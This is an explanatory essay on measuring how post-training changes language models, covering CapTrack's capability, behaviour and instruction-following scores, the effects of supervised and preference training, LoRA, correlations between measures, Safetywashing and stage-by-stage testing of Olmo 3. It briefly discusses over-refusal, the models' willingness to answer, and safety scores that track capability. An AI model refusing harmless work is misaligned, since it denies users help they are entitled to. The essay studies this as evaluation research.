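ECE and exam scores cover only a little of what post-training can change. CapTrack, a test suite by Thede and colleagues, covers much more. It combines 28 existing benchmarks, many of them adapted, and sorts the results into three groups.

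| Group | What it covers | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CAN: ability under ideal prompting | Knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, robustness to rewording and other languages | MMLU-Pro, MATH, HotpotQA, RAGTruth, school mathematics in ten languages |
| WILL: default behaviour | Willingness to answer, completeness, length and formatting | HarmBench, ELI5, first turn of MT-Bench |
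| HOW: carrying out instructions | Explicit constraints, output format, tools, long conversations, long documents, citations | IFEval, FollowBench, BFCL, second turn of MT-Bench, RULER, QASPER |

Some tests reuse the same questions to measure different things. The GSM8K word problems measure mathematical ability when used as written, robustness when reworded, and format adherence when the answer has to be in JSON. They also measure over-refusal, since they are harmless and a model has no reason to refuse them.

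CapTrack reports each result as a change relative to the model's score before the new training. A fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10% and a fall from 40 to 32 as −20%, although both are 8 points. Models that start with high scores therefore look more stable, as the researchers acknowledge.

Thede and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material. They used supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, preference optimisation on 126,000 comparisons, or both in sequence. General material made up at least half of each dataset. All seven models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the study shows the effects of adapting a finished assistant, as a legal publisher might, but not the effects of turning a base model into an assistant.

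The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model is the clearest case for testing widely. After legal training, its robustness across languages fell by 16.4% and its answers became shorter. Testing it only on MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed both changes, because its scores on those benchmarks rose by 0.4% and 0.7%.

### Supervised training and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models much more than preference optimisation did. With the same number of examples, learning rate and mix of subjects, average scores fell by 12.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.7% after preference optimisation. A likely reason is that direct preference optimisation scores each change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which keeps the new model close to it, while supervised fine-tuning has no such constraint.

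The results on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, don't support the explanation that preference training caused less damage because it taught the models less. Average scores across the seven models rose by about 4.3% after preference training and 2.3% after supervised training, though one Llama model accounts for much of both gains.

Not all of the drift was harmful. With supervised legal training, the Gemma models' answers became 39% less verbose, which lawyers might welcome. The largest fall was 55%, in the Gemma models' willingness to answer prompts whose final question the researchers had cut off. CapTrack counts this as a loss, but declining to guess at a missing question is often the right response. Other losses were more clearly harmful, such as a 29% fall in the Llama models' robustness across languages.

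Preference training after supervised training restored some scores, and in the Llama models it cut the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score may reflect padding or rigid habits instead of restored behaviour. Replacing the legal material with general instruction data didn't reliably reduce the losses, so specialisation wasn't the main cause.

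An earlier study, *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024), did start from base models. It compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. For each token a tuned model wrote, the study checked how highly the base model ranked that token at the same point. After LoRA, the tuned model mostly wrote what the base model would have written, differing mainly at the start of each sentence. Full fine-tuning changed whole sentences and made answers less factual, partly because the models borrowed details from similar training examples.

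These results support the view that light tuning mainly changes style, at least with the public instruction data of the time. But in CapTrack, LoRA reduced the damage to other abilities only by also reducing the models' gains in law.

### Whether separate scores measure separate things

A long list of scores is useful only if the scores don't all measure the same thing. To check this, Thede and colleagues correlated the changes in each pair of CapTrack's measures across models, subjects and training methods. The correlation was weaker than 0.3 in 67% of pairs, moderate in 28% and high in 5%, with a median strength of 0.21.

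This is fairly good evidence that one score can't replace the others, but it is weaker than it looks. Seven models, two subjects and three training sequences give at most 42 cases. With that few, unrelated measures would have a median correlation of about 0.1 by chance, so many of the pairs probably are somewhat related. Noise also lowers the measured correlations. If half the variation in each of two measures is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.3.

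Changes in length, formatting and the ability to keep to commitments over a conversation were strongly correlated, which Thede and colleagues attribute to a general shift in style. It is also possible that the judge model scoring the conversations gives higher scores to longer, better-formatted answers, in which case the conversation score partly measures style.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared scores across many models rather than for the same model before and after post-training. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without doing any safety work.

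The two findings are compatible. Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on capability and 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 on safety, a perfect correlation. If each developer then adds safety training that raises the safety score by 10 points and leaves capability unchanged, the correlation is still perfect, even though the training affected only safety. A high correlation across models therefore makes a safety score poor evidence when comparing an old model with a more capable new one, but it is little help in judging whether the score can detect the effect of a particular training stage. Evaluators need to test the same model before and after that stage to find out.

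### Testing every stage of Olmo 3

Outsiders can rarely compare leading commercial models before and after post-training, but they can with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues released its training data and checkpoints from every stage, including pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

Anyone can therefore measure ECE after each stage to see where calibration gets worse. At least for this model, that would help settle the disagreement over whether supervised training or reinforcement learning is responsible. The same approach could show whether refusals become more common during mid-training, when the developers added instructions, or only later. Researchers can also restart from a checkpoint and repeat a stage with different data to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

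Such a result still depends on the order of the training stages. Answers from CapTrack's Llama models became 14% less complete after supervised training, but preference training then raised completeness to 5% above its original level. Part of the apparent gain from preference training may come from repairing damage done in the previous stage, so the effect measured in Olmo 3 may not hold for a model with different earlier training.
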